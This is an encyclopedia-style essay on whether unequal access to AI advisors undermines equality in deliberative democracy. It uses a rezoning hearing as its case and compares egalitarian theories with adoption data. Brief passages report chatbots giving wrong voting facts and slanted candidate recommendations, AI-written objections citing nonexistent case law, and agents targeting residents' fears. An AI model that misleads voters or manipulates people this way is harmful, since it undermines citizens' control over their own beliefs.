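# Democratic deliberation when citizens have unequal access to capable AI advisors

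## Deliberative democracy, AI advisors and the concern about equality

Deliberative democracy is the view that collective decisions are legitimate when they come from free and reasoned exchange among equal citizens. Since the 1980s it has become one of the leading theories of democracy. Citizens now use AI systems to prepare for deliberation by making sense of laws, drafting letters and speeches, and doing research, but some people have much better systems than others. The question is whether this difference damages the equality the theory relies on, or whether cheap AI help reduces the inequality that money, schooling and connections had already produced.

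Suppose a city council is holding a hearing on whether to rezone a block of sixty older rented flats so that a developer can replace it with a tower. Each side will have three minutes to speak. The developer's planning team pays for a premium AI service and runs thirty agents at once (an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision). Some search ten years of council minutes, while others draft the traffic and shading statements or write replies to every objection the neighbours are likely to raise. A tenant in the block uses a free chatbot, which gives her a clear explanation of the zoning code and a decent draft of her speech, but she reaches the day's usage limit before she gets to the developer's relocation plan.

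Real planning disputes already look something like this. Duck (2026), writing for surveyors in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, says that developers use AI to draft planning statements and collate environmental assessments, residents use it to generate objections, and planning authorities use it to process cases.

### Deliberative democracy

Joshua Cohen gave the idea an early and influential formulation in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Peter's *Deliberative Democracy* quotes its central claim, that citizens justify the terms on which they live together "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". According to Gutmann and Thompson's *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they want to impose. These must be reasons that the people affected can understand and that people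 seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. The exchange ends in a decision that binds everyone for a time, though anyone may challenge it later.

In the rezoning case, then, the council owes the tenant a reason and may not simply tell her that the developer has five votes out of nine. The requirement that reasons be understandable also applies to the developer's arguments. Gutmann and Thompson allow citizens to rely on experts if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in terms citizens can follow and citizens have some independent reason to trust them. A four-hundred-page technical submission that no tenant can get through before the hearing falls short of the requirement to be understandable, even if it is sound. A chatbot that turned it into plain language would fix part of this problem.

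Moscrop and Warren, in *When is Deliberation Democratic?*, argue that deliberation is democratic when people have equal opportunities to take part and its processes and outcomes are equitable. They point out that a body can deliberate without being democratic. John Rawls, for example, regarded the US Supreme Court as a pre-eminent deliberative body, although it is remote from democratic control. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes the same demand for equality as a requirement that participants speak and be heard on "roughly equal terms".

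Aggregative theories of democracy, by contrast, rest on counting votes. They take people's preferences as given and look for a fair way to add them up, without requiring anyone to justify a preference. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, objected that this treats citizens like shoppers. A shopper's choice mostly affects the shopper, while a voter's choice affects other people, who can reasonably ask for an explanation. Gutmann and Thompson recount how Oregon tried both methods in the early 1990s. A state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments for its publicly funded health care for the poor, mainly by cost-benefit calculation, and placed capping a tooth well above an appendectomy. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and produced a list that most observers thought better. The legislature still had to vote, because deliberation has no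 built-in rule for settling a disagreement. The two methods also make different demands on equality. Peter, in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, notes that aggregative theories rely on one person, one vote, whereas deliberative legitimacy requires access to the institutions where public argument happens. Having an AI advisor may affect how much weight a tenant's argument carries, even though it does not change the weight of her ballot.

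Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, follows Elster in describing bargaining as interaction with force in the background. Threats and promises move the parties, and the outcome depends on their resources and how they use them. In arguing, people claim that what they say is valid. A developer who warns that it will take its jobs to the next city is bargaining, and what matters is whether the council believes the warning. A developer who argues that its tower will house more people than it displaces is making a claim that tenants can check. Eriksen concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since a threat is easy to present as a forecast. Power also matters to deliberation itself. In a passage that Farrell (2009) reproduces in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, Cohen explains that the ideal procedure assumes away inequalities of power, but that real arrangements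 must give people some confidence that reasons will prevail, and gross inequality destroys that confidence. A rough balance of power may be necessary before the stronger side listens at all. Cohen denies that this turns deliberation back into bargaining, just as a mathematician may need coffee to concentrate on a proof without the coffee being part of the proof. The worry about AI is mainly about whether roughly equal access to advice is one of these background conditions.

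### AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system that helps a person argue, understand law or policy, draft documents, or act on that person's behalf. The simplest use is explanation, such as telling someone what a zoning notice means for her lease. She can also have the system research which policies the developer's application might breach, draft an objection, and play the developer's lawyer while she practises her answers.

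Commercial products already combine several of these jobs. In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to look for grounds to object to a planning application and to write letters and speeches for committee hearings. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* reports that such work once required expertise or costly legal advice. The quality is uneven, and Planning Portal's *Planning news 13 November 2025* (2025) relayed reports of AI-written objections that cited nonexistent case law and appeal decisions.

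Help with expression may matter as much as help with law. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Sharoff on people who struggle to put their experience into language that public debate recognises. AI can make official language readable and turn an everyday grievance into an argument. For example, a tenant may know that the last relocation scheme left her neighbour two bus rides from his dialysis clinic, but not realise that this is a good reason to oppose the plan.

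Agents go further than advisors because they do the work themselves. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that people use agents more as delegates than as tools, and that running many in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to owning better software. Agents can also negotiate with or bid against each other on behalf of their users. In the rezoning case, the developer has in effect hired thirty junior staff for the week, but it may not get thirty times the benefit, since Sharp and colleagues also cite evidence that returns fall sharply when the agents are very similar.

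Officials who hear citizens' arguments may also have AI advisors. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) drew on the ChatGPT transcripts of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (population about 20,000), who used the chatbot to write laws and policies. *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had it turn another county's proposed data-centre rules into a Kingsland ordinance, which the city council passed unanimously. A landowner later sought to rezone about 700 acres of forest for a technology park. Spell had not convened the public hearing that state law required, where residents could have used arguments prepared with their own AI advisors. While answering angry residents, he asked ChatGPT to reword an email "without sound like we broke the law".

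### Being advised and being targeted

A person is *advised* by an AI system when she directs it, meaning that she sets the goal, asks the questions and can stop. She is *targeted* when somebody else directs the system to change her opinion or behaviour. If the developer's agents write a different letter to each of the sixty households, playing on what each seems to fear, the tenants are targeted, while the developer's staff who use the same agents are advised.

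A single campaign often uses AI both to advise its organisers and to target voters. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes political players and advocacy groups that use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. Drafting an initiative counts as advice to the organisers, and persuading voters counts as targeting, at least where the system itself writes to them or talks with them. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues) likewise discusses AI that gives citizens balanced information or tells them their rights, alongside AI that campaigns could use to tailor messages to individual voters.

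The distinction matters because the harms and remedies differ. Someone without an advisor may fail to find or express her own best case, while someone under a targeted campaign may lose some control over what she believes. Giving every tenant a good advisor directly addresses the first harm, but it helps with the second only when a tenant thinks to ask the advisor about a campaign letter she receives.

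Some cases fall between the two. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the US midterm elections that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A voter who asked for information and received a recommendation has only partly directed the system. The advice may also be more slanted for some voters than for others. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, find in a formal model that better-informed people receive more informative and less politically slanted advice. If real chatbots behave like the model, the people who most need neutral help will get less of it from the same product.

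### The argument

The concern about equality can be written as a short argument.

1. Deliberation is legitimate only if citizens have some form of equal opportunity for influence.
2. AI advisors raise a person's capacity to influence decisions.
3. Access to AI advisors is unequal.
4. Nothing offsets the difference.

Therefore, unequal access to AI advisors erodes political equality, and with it the legitimacy of the decisions.

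In premise 1, opportunity for influence means a citizen's chance of affecting a decision if they try. A neighbour who could have spoken but chose not to has not lost any opportunity. Cohen's list of what deliberation requires, which Peter quotes, includes "equal opportunities for effective influence" alongside equal voting rights. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny to claim that informal inequalities of influence threaten citizens' equal standing no less than formal ones do. If he is right, giving everyone three minutes at the microphone is not enough to secure equal standing. The phrase "some form of" leaves a dispute open, and the section "What kind of equality democratic deliberation requires" discusses the rival accounts.

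Premise 2 has to mean that *better* advice brings noticeably more influence than basic advice. If a free chatbot gives nearly all the help that thirty premium agents give, then AI advisors raise people's influence and access to the best ones is unequal, but that inequality makes little difference to influence. The argument also depends on what kind of influence is at issue. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* describes a common deliberative ideal on which each speaker's influence should match the strength of their reasons. By that standard, a developer who finds a better argument with AI has earned whatever extra influence it brings. The objection has to be that the tenant had equally good reasons that never reached the council, or that volume and polish brought influence that should have come from reasons. "When a gap in advice becomes a gap in influence" examines the general link,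 and "Persuading other citizens", "Legal argument and self-represented litigants", "Lobbying and policy analysis" and "Letters, public comments and objections to officials" cover the evidence for each setting.

Premise 3 is the easiest to believe. Sharp and colleagues distinguish availability (whether a person can use an agent at all), quality and quantity, and access can be unequal in any of these. About half of US adults reported using chatbots in a 2026 Pew survey, so the gap may now lie more in quality and quantity than in availability. Some people also choose not to use chatbots, which is not obviously an injustice. "Who has which AI advisor, and how well it serves them" has the data.

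Most of the policy argument is about premise 4. Officials might discount polish, or human advocates might compensate for unequal access to AI advice. Governments could also supply AI advice to everybody ("Publicly provided AI advisors"), or a forum could give all its participants the same system ("Sharing one AI system among all participants"). *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two similar proposals for interactions between agents: a baseline service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It suggests that a solution is unlikely to come easily.

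### The baseline

The word "erodes" in the conclusion implies a comparison, most sensibly with the same hearing without AI. That hearing would also have been unequal, since the developer would have brought a law firm, a planning consultant and perhaps a lobbyist who knew the councillors personally, while the tenant would have brought a handwritten page.

Deliberative theorists have long known that deliberation can be unequal. Elster (1986) observed that when participation demands a lot, those who take part come disproportionately from a privileged part of the population. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, complained that deliberative theory offered little guidance to people acting under material and political inequality. Even Oregon's well-regarded consultation on rationing medical treatment included few of the poor citizens affected. Tessler, Evans and Bakker (2026), in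 *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite the political scientist James Fishkin's point that broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality often trade off, so the problem is not only a lack of goodwill.

AI advice could have a levelling effect, narrowing an existing gap by helping the weaker party more, or a widening effect, helping the stronger party more. We cannot tell which from unequal access alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI the developer's case carries a weight of 10 with the council and the tenant's a weight of 2. If AI raises these to 12 and 6, the gap narrows even though the developer has the better system. If AI raises them to 25 and 4, the tenant's case is twice as strong as before but further behind the developer's.

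AI advisors could narrow or widen inequality among citizens, and both outcomes have defenders. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful scenario in which AI spreads knowledge cheaply and fairly equally, so that ordinary citizens can check politicians' claims without the time and expertise that checking now takes. Objector's co-founder, who has a commercial interest in the service, says in The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that it "levels the playing field" for residents who cannot afford planning consultants. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors could overwhelm public consultations with large numbers of agents, but grant that widely available agents could strengthen grassroots groups. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* cites early evidence that the weaker agent predictably loses in negotiations between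 agents, but treats it as an open question whether such inequality is more troubling than the kinds we already have. If a study found that tenants write better objections with a free chatbot than without one, that would show a benefit to tenants, but judging the effect on equality would also require measuring what the developer gained.

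## What kind of equality democratic deliberation requires

Even if researchers measured exactly what the tenant and the developer each gained from AI, people would still disagree about whether the remaining gap was acceptable. Some democratic theorists hold a *threshold standard*, on which every citizen should have enough capacity to take part in politics, and differences above that level matter little or not at all. Others hold a *gap standard*, on which a difference between two citizens can be wrong even when the one with less has plenty. The same AI advisor could meet the threshold standard but fail the gap standard if it lifted the tenant over the threshold while a better advisor lifted someone else much further.

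These theories are about citizens, and a development company is not one, so the rezoning case needs a second resident. A homeowner on the next street wants the tower because it will bring a supermarket and raise the value of his house. He pays for a premium AI service and has a dozen agents working on the council's records. The tenant has a free chatbot with a daily limit. She and the homeowner are equally clever, care equally about the result, and have one vote each. Suppose the free chatbot is good enough for her to understand the zoning notice, find the council's relocation policy and give a clear three-minute speech. The homeowner can do all this, and he also arrives with an answer to every point she makes and a costed relocation scheme that makes her objection look unnecessary.

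### Political poverty

The philosopher James Bohman uses the term *political poverty* for the inability of groups of citizens to take part effectively in the democratic process. Peter quotes his description of its consequences, "public exclusion and political inclusion". Politically poor citizens cannot start a public discussion of their concerns or affect one that others have started, yet the decision binds them, and officials may take their silence for consent. Bohman therefore proposes that nobody should be systematically excluded from democratic decisions, and that nobody should be counted as consenting without having had an opportunity to voice dissent.

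The tenant is above Bohman's threshold. Without an advisor she might have fallen below it, because she could have misread the notice and missed the deadline, and the council could then have recorded that nobody in the block objected. By this standard, the homeowner's agents matter only if they raise the threshold, which they could. If he and his allies send in four hundred detailed submissions, and overworked planning staff start to skim anything without policy references, a speech that used to be adequate no longer is. The tenant would then become politically poor without losing any of her abilities.

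An AI advisor may also fail to help people whose political poverty has little to do with resources. Martikainen's *Political Poverty as the Loss of Experiential Freedom* distinguishes poverty of resources, opportunities and capabilities from a loss of the experience of political freedom, in which people stop seeing themselves as capable participants. A tenant who has had three petitions ignored and concluded that people like her do not count may never ask an AI advisor for help.

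### Equal opportunity for influence

The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson criticise Bohman for requiring only a minimum. They call for equal opportunity of political influence, which has two parts in the passage Peter quotes from their 1997 essay. Differences between citizens must not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage, so everyone needs the personal resources to take part effectively. Differences must not give anyone an unfair advantage either, which makes theirs a gap standard.

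Knight and Johnson also name three capacities that citizens need. The first is the capacity to form authentic preferences, because people in bad conditions tend to adapt their wishes to those conditions. A tenant who has always had damp walls may not think to ask for dry ones in the relocation scheme. The second is the effective use of cultural resources, since members of minority groups often have to make their case in a public language that others have shaped. Knight and Johnson give most weight to the third, basic cognitive abilities and skills, and cite research linking childhood poverty to weaker intellectual capacities in adults. They conclude that equality in deliberation requires limits on social and economic inequality.

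An AI advisor could partly make up for missing skills, for example by condensing a long planning report. Its effect on authentic preferences is harder to judge. It might help the tenant discover that she wants to stay in the neighbourhood more than she wants compensation, but it might also create that preference. Black (2025), in *AI and Democratic Equality*, draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh to argue that citizens need control over how they form and revise their beliefs if they are to represent themselves politically.

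Black argues that Elizabeth Anderson's ideal of an equal capability for full political participation requires a fair distribution of free time and of resources that contribute to knowledge. Fair shares need not be equal. A disabled voter may need more time to get to a polling station, and by the same reasoning a tenant who left school at fifteen may need a better advisor than the homeowner has. Black also counts time as free only when it is not under systematic surveillance, and notes that over half of US workers have no legal protection against dismissal for political views they express outside work. If the tenant's only good advisor is an account that her employer pays for and can read, it helps her less than it appears to.

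Knight and Johnson would probably consider the homeowner's dozen agents an unfair advantage, even though the tenant can make her case. They do not object to people winning with better reasons, but the homeowner could search ten years of records because he could pay for it, and the tenant had just as much reason to want the search done.

Peter calls the difficulty with demanding this much the political egalitarian's dilemma. A *weak* criterion of political equality covers all-purpose means such as rights and income, while a *strong* criterion covers people's ability to use those means effectively. The weak criterion can miss large differences in what people can actually do. A council could meet it by giving each resident the same AI account, even if a tenant who works nights has no time to use it. The strong criterion requires someone to settle contested questions before deliberation begins.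 A city that guarantees every resident an advisor designed to foster sound civic reasoning has already decided what sound reasoning is. Residents who think the advisor embodies the majority's assumptions will find that the debate presupposes it, so they can no longer contest it there. Peter sees this as a reason to favour the weak criterion, and also thinks that citizens must be able to reopen the conditions of deliberation when they prove too weak or too strong. Any government that provides advisors as a guaranteed minimum will face the same dilemma.

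### Fair value and insulation from wealth

The philosopher John Rawls accepted economic inequalities if they benefit even the worst-off, but he did not accept political inequalities on the same terms. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he required that the political liberties have their "fair value", meaning that citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" have a roughly equal chance of influencing policy and gaining office, whatever their economic and social class. This standard allows gaps in political influence due to ability or motivation, but not gaps due to class.

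The homeowner and the tenant have equal ability and motivation. If the homeowner has his advisor because he is richer, and it gives him a noticeably better chance of swaying the council, their political liberties do not have their fair value. If they both used the same free chatbot, and he spent four evenings on it while she spent one, she would have no complaint unless a second job kept her from using it on the other three.

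AI advisors make Rawls's test harder to apply because they substitute for some of the gifts he held constant. Before AI, a poor resident who wrote brilliantly could outdo a rich one who wrote badly. If both now have competent drafts, the outcome may depend more on who can afford the better system, or on who has the stronger case. Rawls compares people with similar gifts, so his standard gives no direct reason to help a weak writer catch up with a good one, although this is one of the most obvious uses of an AI advisor.

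In practice, nobody can see who is similarly gifted and motivated. *Democracy Needs Reach* applies the Rawlsian idea to social media. On this view, equally ambitious people with the same talent for attracting listeners should be equally likely to get attention. But a platform cannot tell whether someone has a small audience because of unfair circumstances or because people find her dull. The paper therefore proposes a guaranteed minimum, for example 500 views for each of up to ten political posts a week, which would go to undeserving speakers as well as deserving ones. So a theorist may hold a gap standard and still recommend a floor, on the grounds that it is feasible and better than the present arrangement.

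Harry Brighouse argues for "equal availability of political influence", which he thinks requires insulating politics from inequalities of income and wealth. We could apply this to AI advice by checking whether residents who spend more on advisors get their way more often, and whether the spending is the cause, without comparing anyone's talents. If so, the homeowner's advantage is wrong even though the tenant's chatbot served her well. The council could try to remove it by giving everybody the same advisor, or by learning to discount anything premium advisors add other than better reasons.

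Brighouse argues that equality should be a stricter requirement in politics than in economics. If higher pay induces some people to produce more, everybody can end up with more goods. But political influence, in his view, is a competitive good, so a person can gain more of it only if someone else has less.

### Why a gap might make someone inferior

Niko Kolodny's 2014 objection to unequal influence concerns relations between citizens. The worry is that if one person can systematically secure the political outcomes he wants at another's expense, she stands below him, and having an equal vote does little to make up for that. Kolodny's notion of informal opportunity covers resources such as wealth and leisure that people can use "to acquire information or influence the votes of others", and a good AI advisor helps people do both.

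On this view the tenant can have a complaint even if the council is right to approve the tower, and even if she did not want to speak, because the complaint is about her standing. *Democracy Needs Reach* gives the example of a law that would reduce the voting weight of people who rarely vote. The law would insult even those who never intended to vote, because it would treat them as unworthy of a power that others keep.

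Losing one hearing would not make the tenant anyone's inferior. Kolodny's worry applies much better if the homeowner and people like him also prevail over school boundaries, bus routes and rent rules, year after year, because they have better advisors. It would also apply if officials came to expect them to win and stopped taking people with worse advisors seriously. A single dispute is therefore weak evidence of whether this standard is met.

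The legal theorist Erin Miller argues that a speaker needs an audience to develop her views and maintain her self-respect, but that a modest audience is enough, and each additional listener then adds less. *Democracy Needs Reach* accepts this for self-respect but denies it for political influence, since speakers compete for the same limited attention. AI advice can help people both understand an issue and compete for influence over it. The homeowner's understanding of the zoning code does not make the tenant understand it any less, so a threshold seems the right standard for explanation. But his fifteen well-researched objections to her proposal do compete with her arguments if councillors have twelve minutes to consider the application. How much the gap in access matters depends on how much of an advisor's value lies in helping people understand and how much in helping them win a contest.

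### Dworkin on impact and influence

In a 1987 essay on political equality, Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of political power. A citizen's *impact* is the difference she can make on her own, by voting for one option or another. Her *influence* also includes the difference she makes by leading other people to vote or think as she does. Dworkin thought that democracy should give ordinary citizens equal impact but should not aim at equal influence. People have more influence when others trust them, or when they argue well or give more of their lives to politics. Equalising influence would require citizens to hold back arguments they believed in once they had used up their share. Where money buys influence, Dworkin traced the wrong to the unfair distribution of money.

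The tenant and the homeowner have equal impact, since each has one vote. The homeowner's advisor increases only his influence, and Dworkin would not treat that difference as a wrong in itself. Dworkin might still object that the homeowner has more wealth than a just society would allow, but the remedy is redistribution, which would leave people free to spend their fair share on advisors.

Writing about American campaign finance in 1996, Dworkin called for everyone to have a "fair and reasonably equal opportunity" to get other people to listen. *Democracy Needs Reach* quotes a later passage in which he calls for giving people without money or influence "a real chance to make their voices heard", though never by censoring others. The later passage reads like a minimum for everyone, while the earlier one is closer to a limit on the gap between people. A tenant with a capable free chatbot probably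 has a real chance, if the council listens. Whether her opportunity is reasonably equal to the homeowner's depends on how much of an advantage his AI agents give him.

The analogy between an AI advisor and personal persuasiveness is open to challenge because acceptable influence in Dworkin's examples comes from a person's own reputation, conviction or skill, while the homeowner rents his agents by the month. A defender of the analogy could answer that the homeowner still has to decide what to argue and direct the agents, much as a person who buys books still has to read them. This answer is more convincing when he uses the agents to think through his position than when they produce it for him.

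### Estlund on unequal input and better decisions

A different argument against strict equality is that it can make decisions worse. In *Political Quality*, Estlund (2000) accepts equal votes and equal legal rights but argues against the further demand that political influence not depend on differences of wealth or rank. He distinguishes *input*, the absolute quantity of a person's political participation, from *influence*, her share of everybody's input. Brighouse is right that influence is competitive, because shares must add up to one, but input is not, since everyone could write more letters to their representative.

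In the invented case, AI raises the developer's weight from 10 to 25 and the tenant's from 2 to 4. If these weights are inputs, the tenant's input rises while her influence falls from 2/12, about 17 per cent, to 4/29, about 14 per cent. For strict egalitarians, only the fall matters. Estlund thinks the rise also matters, because more discussion tends to produce better decisions. He compares a debate in which one side speaks for sixty minutes and the other for fifty with one in which each side has two minutes. An onlooker would probably learn more from the unequal debate. Estlund adds that it would be unfair to *assign* the two sides different times. In his example both may speak for sixty minutes, but one side lacks the leisure or strength to go on past fifty.

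Estlund argues that extra input can outweigh some extra inequality, but that an increase which leaves out a substantial group normally does more harm than good. People who can slant the system in their own favour often do so, sometimes because they do not know others' legitimate interests, and greater inequality gives them more scope. In his simple model, if inequality stays the same, each extra unit of input closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the present quality of decisions and infallibility. With a fraction of 10 per cent, quality would rise from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595, so each addition brings less than the one before.

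His condition for accepting unequal input has three parts:

- Every citizen has more input than she would have under the best available equal distribution.
- The additional input makes just decisions more likely, after subtracting the harm that the inequality does.
- The justification does not rely on what he calls invidious comparisons, such as a claim that the rich or the educated are wiser than other citizens.

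Estlund illustrates the condition with campaign money. In his example, citizens buy political vouchers at prices that rise steeply with each purchase, and the surcharge subsidises the input of others. An equal scheme would raise $1 million. If five groups of 2,000 voters each buy between one and five vouchers, at $50 for the first and about $469 for the fifth, the total comes to about $5.13 million. Richer citizens have more input than poorer ones, but the poorer ones still have more than they would under the equal scheme.

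Applied to AI advice, the condition compares the tenant's position with the one she would have if everyone had the best advisor that could be provided equally, not with having no advisor. If the city could afford a good advisor for every resident, the homeowner's premium service would not be necessary for her gain, and his advantage would fail the test. If equality required banning everything better than a free chatbot, the inequality might pass, provided that some of what he pays improves the advice she gets. This could happen if premium subscriptions funded the free tier, or if a levy on heavy use paid for other people's advisors, as the voucher surcharge does.

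The homeowner's advisor must also improve the decision. The whole council is better informed if his agents discover that the developer's traffic model omits a school, but it learns nothing new if they send two hundred versions of a letter it has already read. Estlund measures input in money for simplicity, and this measure becomes unreliable when text is almost free and time to read it is scarce. His example of the two debates assumes that the onlooker stays to the end. A councillor with four hundred submissions and one evening will not read them all, so additional input may displace the tenant's.

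The example of the two debates has a weakness, because the equal debate is also far too short. Most people would prefer a debate with forty minutes for each side to one with sixty against fifty, which suggests that we dislike the two-minute debate because two minutes are not enough. Estlund can reply that forty minutes each may not be available, and for campaign money he may be right. But giving another citizen access to an existing AI model costs much less than giving her another hour of a planning lawyer's time, so a high level of equal advice looks more attainable than a high level of equal legal help. That weakens the case for inequality in advice, although running many agents for long periods still costs money.

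Egalitarians have also argued that unequal influence expresses disrespect and deprives some people of the means to understand and articulate their own values. Estlund answers that inequality expresses disrespect only when disrespect is the reason for it, and that one person's being more articulate doesn't make anyone else less so. The second answer works well against the complaint that the tenant cannot express herself, since the free chatbot lets her do so. But Kolodny's complaint is about the position she is in if others regularly get their way over her, and their good intentions do not change it.

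Thomas Christiano, who also defends political equality, challenges Estlund by Estlund's own standard, arguing that equality in discussion *improves* outcomes. Estlund replies that Christiano asks for equal access, not equal participation, and that only what people actually contribute can affect the quality of a decision. Likewise, if everyone in the city had an AI account but half never opened theirs, access would be equal, but the accounts would contribute no more to the council's decision than if only the other half had received them.

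### Speaking in the approved manner

The standards so far mostly assume that good arguments deserve influence. Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), and Iris Marion Young, in several works of the 1990s, objected that the standard for a good argument itself gives some people an advantage. Deliberation in practice favours people who speak calmly, in general terms and in an orderly way. The privileged and well educated learn to speak like this early, while others may sound angry, anecdotal or confused even when they have excellent reasons. Sanders added that some people get less of a hearing because of who they are, whatever they say. She proposed that citizens should also give testimony, describing their own experience without having to turn it into an argument about the common good. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as legitimate forms of political communication.

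Deveaux, who draws on both, adds that subordination in private and social life carries over into deliberation. The tenant may speak fluently but leave out the broken boiler because her landlord is in the room. The discussion of AI systems shared by a whole forum returns to the evidence on whose views prevail in deliberating groups.

AI advisors can supply the approved manner on request. For an individual tenant, this answers part of the objection. She no longer needs a degree to write a submission that planning staff will recognise as serious, and the advisor can remove clues to her class or first language that might prejudice a reader. It helps her much less when she speaks to the councillors, who can see and hear her.

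The same help may entrench the problem for deliberation as a whole. Suppose she tells the chatbot how her neighbour ended up two bus rides from his dialysis clinic, and it produces a paragraph on "adverse effects on healthcare accessibility". The council can now process her point, but it has not had to learn to listen to a story. If most submissions arrive in this form, residents who write in their own words may look careless, and people will need an advisor to be taken seriously. Officials may also find that polished writing is no longer informative and turn to more expensive signals, such as a consultant's letterhead, which would hurt the people the advisor was supposed to help.

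Much depends on what the advisor does by default. It could ask the tenant what happened next, help her tell the story well, and add one sentence on which council policy it bears on. That would be closer to what Young wanted than translating the story into planning prose. Researchers could test the worry by giving officials the same testimony in the speaker's words and in an advisor's, and repeating the comparison as advisors became common. If officials gave the speaker's own version less weight over time, the advisors would be entrenching the approved manner of speaking, even while every user benefited.

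The table applies each standard to the tenant and the homeowner, assuming that her free chatbot gives her a decent minimum.

| Standard | Is the gap above a decent minimum a wrong? | What evidence would show a wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Bohman: no political poverty | No, unless the gap raises the level a citizen needs to be heard | Groups that cannot get their concerns discussed, or whose silence officials treat as consent |
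| Knight and Johnson: equal opportunity of influence | Yes, when it gives someone an unfair advantage | Better advisors changing outcomes between citizens with equally good reasons |
| Rawls: fair value of political liberties | Yes, when it follows economic or social class | Richer citizens having more success than poorer ones of similar ability and motivation, because of their advisors |
| Brighouse: equally available influence | Yes, when wealth buys it | Spending on advisors causing greater influence on decisions |
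| Kolodny: no relations of inferiority | Yes, when it is systematic | The same people prevailing over the same others across many decisions, with better advisors as a cause |
| Dworkin: equal impact and a real chance to be heard | Not in itself | Unequal votes, citizens with no real chance of attention, or an unjust distribution of the wealth that buys advisors |
| Estlund: unequal input for better decisions | Only when it fails his condition | A feasible equal scheme that gives the worst-advised citizens at least as much input, or no gain in the justice of decisions |
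| Sanders and Young: no privilege for the approved manner | Yes, when it rewards manner over substance | Officials giving the same testimony less weight in the speaker's own words than in an advisor's |

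## Who has which AI advisor, and how well it serves them

How typical the tenant and the homeowner are depends on who uses AI, what they pay for it and what the money buys. Sharp and colleagues group these facts under availability, quality and quantity. Availability depends on whether a company offers an agent in a person's country, whether the law allows it, whether the infrastructure to run it exists, and whether the person can afford it and manage its language and interface. Quality covers the underlying model's knowledge and reasoning, its speed and reliability, its behavioural tendencies, and its access to outside systems such as databases. Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. The three can vary separately, since a company can offer good reasoning for free and still charge for the tools that let an advisor act.

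### Who uses a chatbot

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults. In it, 41 per cent of lower-income adults said they ever use an AI chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of middle-income and 66 per cent of upper-income adults. The age gap was wider, with 66 per cent of adults under 30 using one compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to use one, at 49 and 50 per cent.

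Daily use is less common and also falls with age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), from the same survey, puts it at 31 per cent for adults under 30, 34 per cent for those aged 30 to 49, 19 per cent for those aged 50 to 64, and 7 per cent for those 65 and over. If most of the tenant's neighbours are retired, she may be the only person in the block who thinks to ask a chatbot about the zoning notice.

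Cost does not seem to be the main barrier for most non-users. Gottfried and colleagues asked them about five possible reasons, and six in ten named lack of interest as a major one, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third named not knowing how to use a chatbot. About seven in ten thought it unlikely that they would start within a year. Some have presumably made a considered choice, but others may lack interest because they don't know what a chatbot could do for them. One in five lower-income adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4 per cent of upper-income adults, and people who have never heard of chatbots cannot have decided against using them. A city that wanted to help the non-users in the tenant's block would probably achieve more by sending someone to show them how a chatbot can help draft an objection than by paying for subscriptions.

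ChatGPT has spread quickly outside the US. Sharp and colleagues cite research that credits its plain-language interface for its rapid growth in low- and middle-income countries, where it has far outpaced more technical AI tools. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also describes an increasingly global and diverse user base. Usage records leave out people who don't use ChatGPT, so surveys such as Pew's are more useful for judging gaps in use.

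People have also changed what they ask for. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1 per cent. One in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey that the political scientist Andrew Hall describes in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026).

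### What a paid plan adds

Few ChatGPT users pay for it. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users. The subscriber count includes business plans, so the share of users who pay for it themselves is smaller.

The share of people who pay for AI rises with income, but not steeply. The card-data company Consumer Edge found that in the first quarter of 2026, between about 2.4 and 3.7 per cent of US consumers in each income group below $150,000 paid for an AI subscription, as did about 5 per cent of those above $150,000. All these shares had roughly doubled in a year. The data leave out free use and anything an employer pays for. Few people paid for AI themselves even in the richest group, so the homeowner with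 a premium service is unusual among homeowners too.

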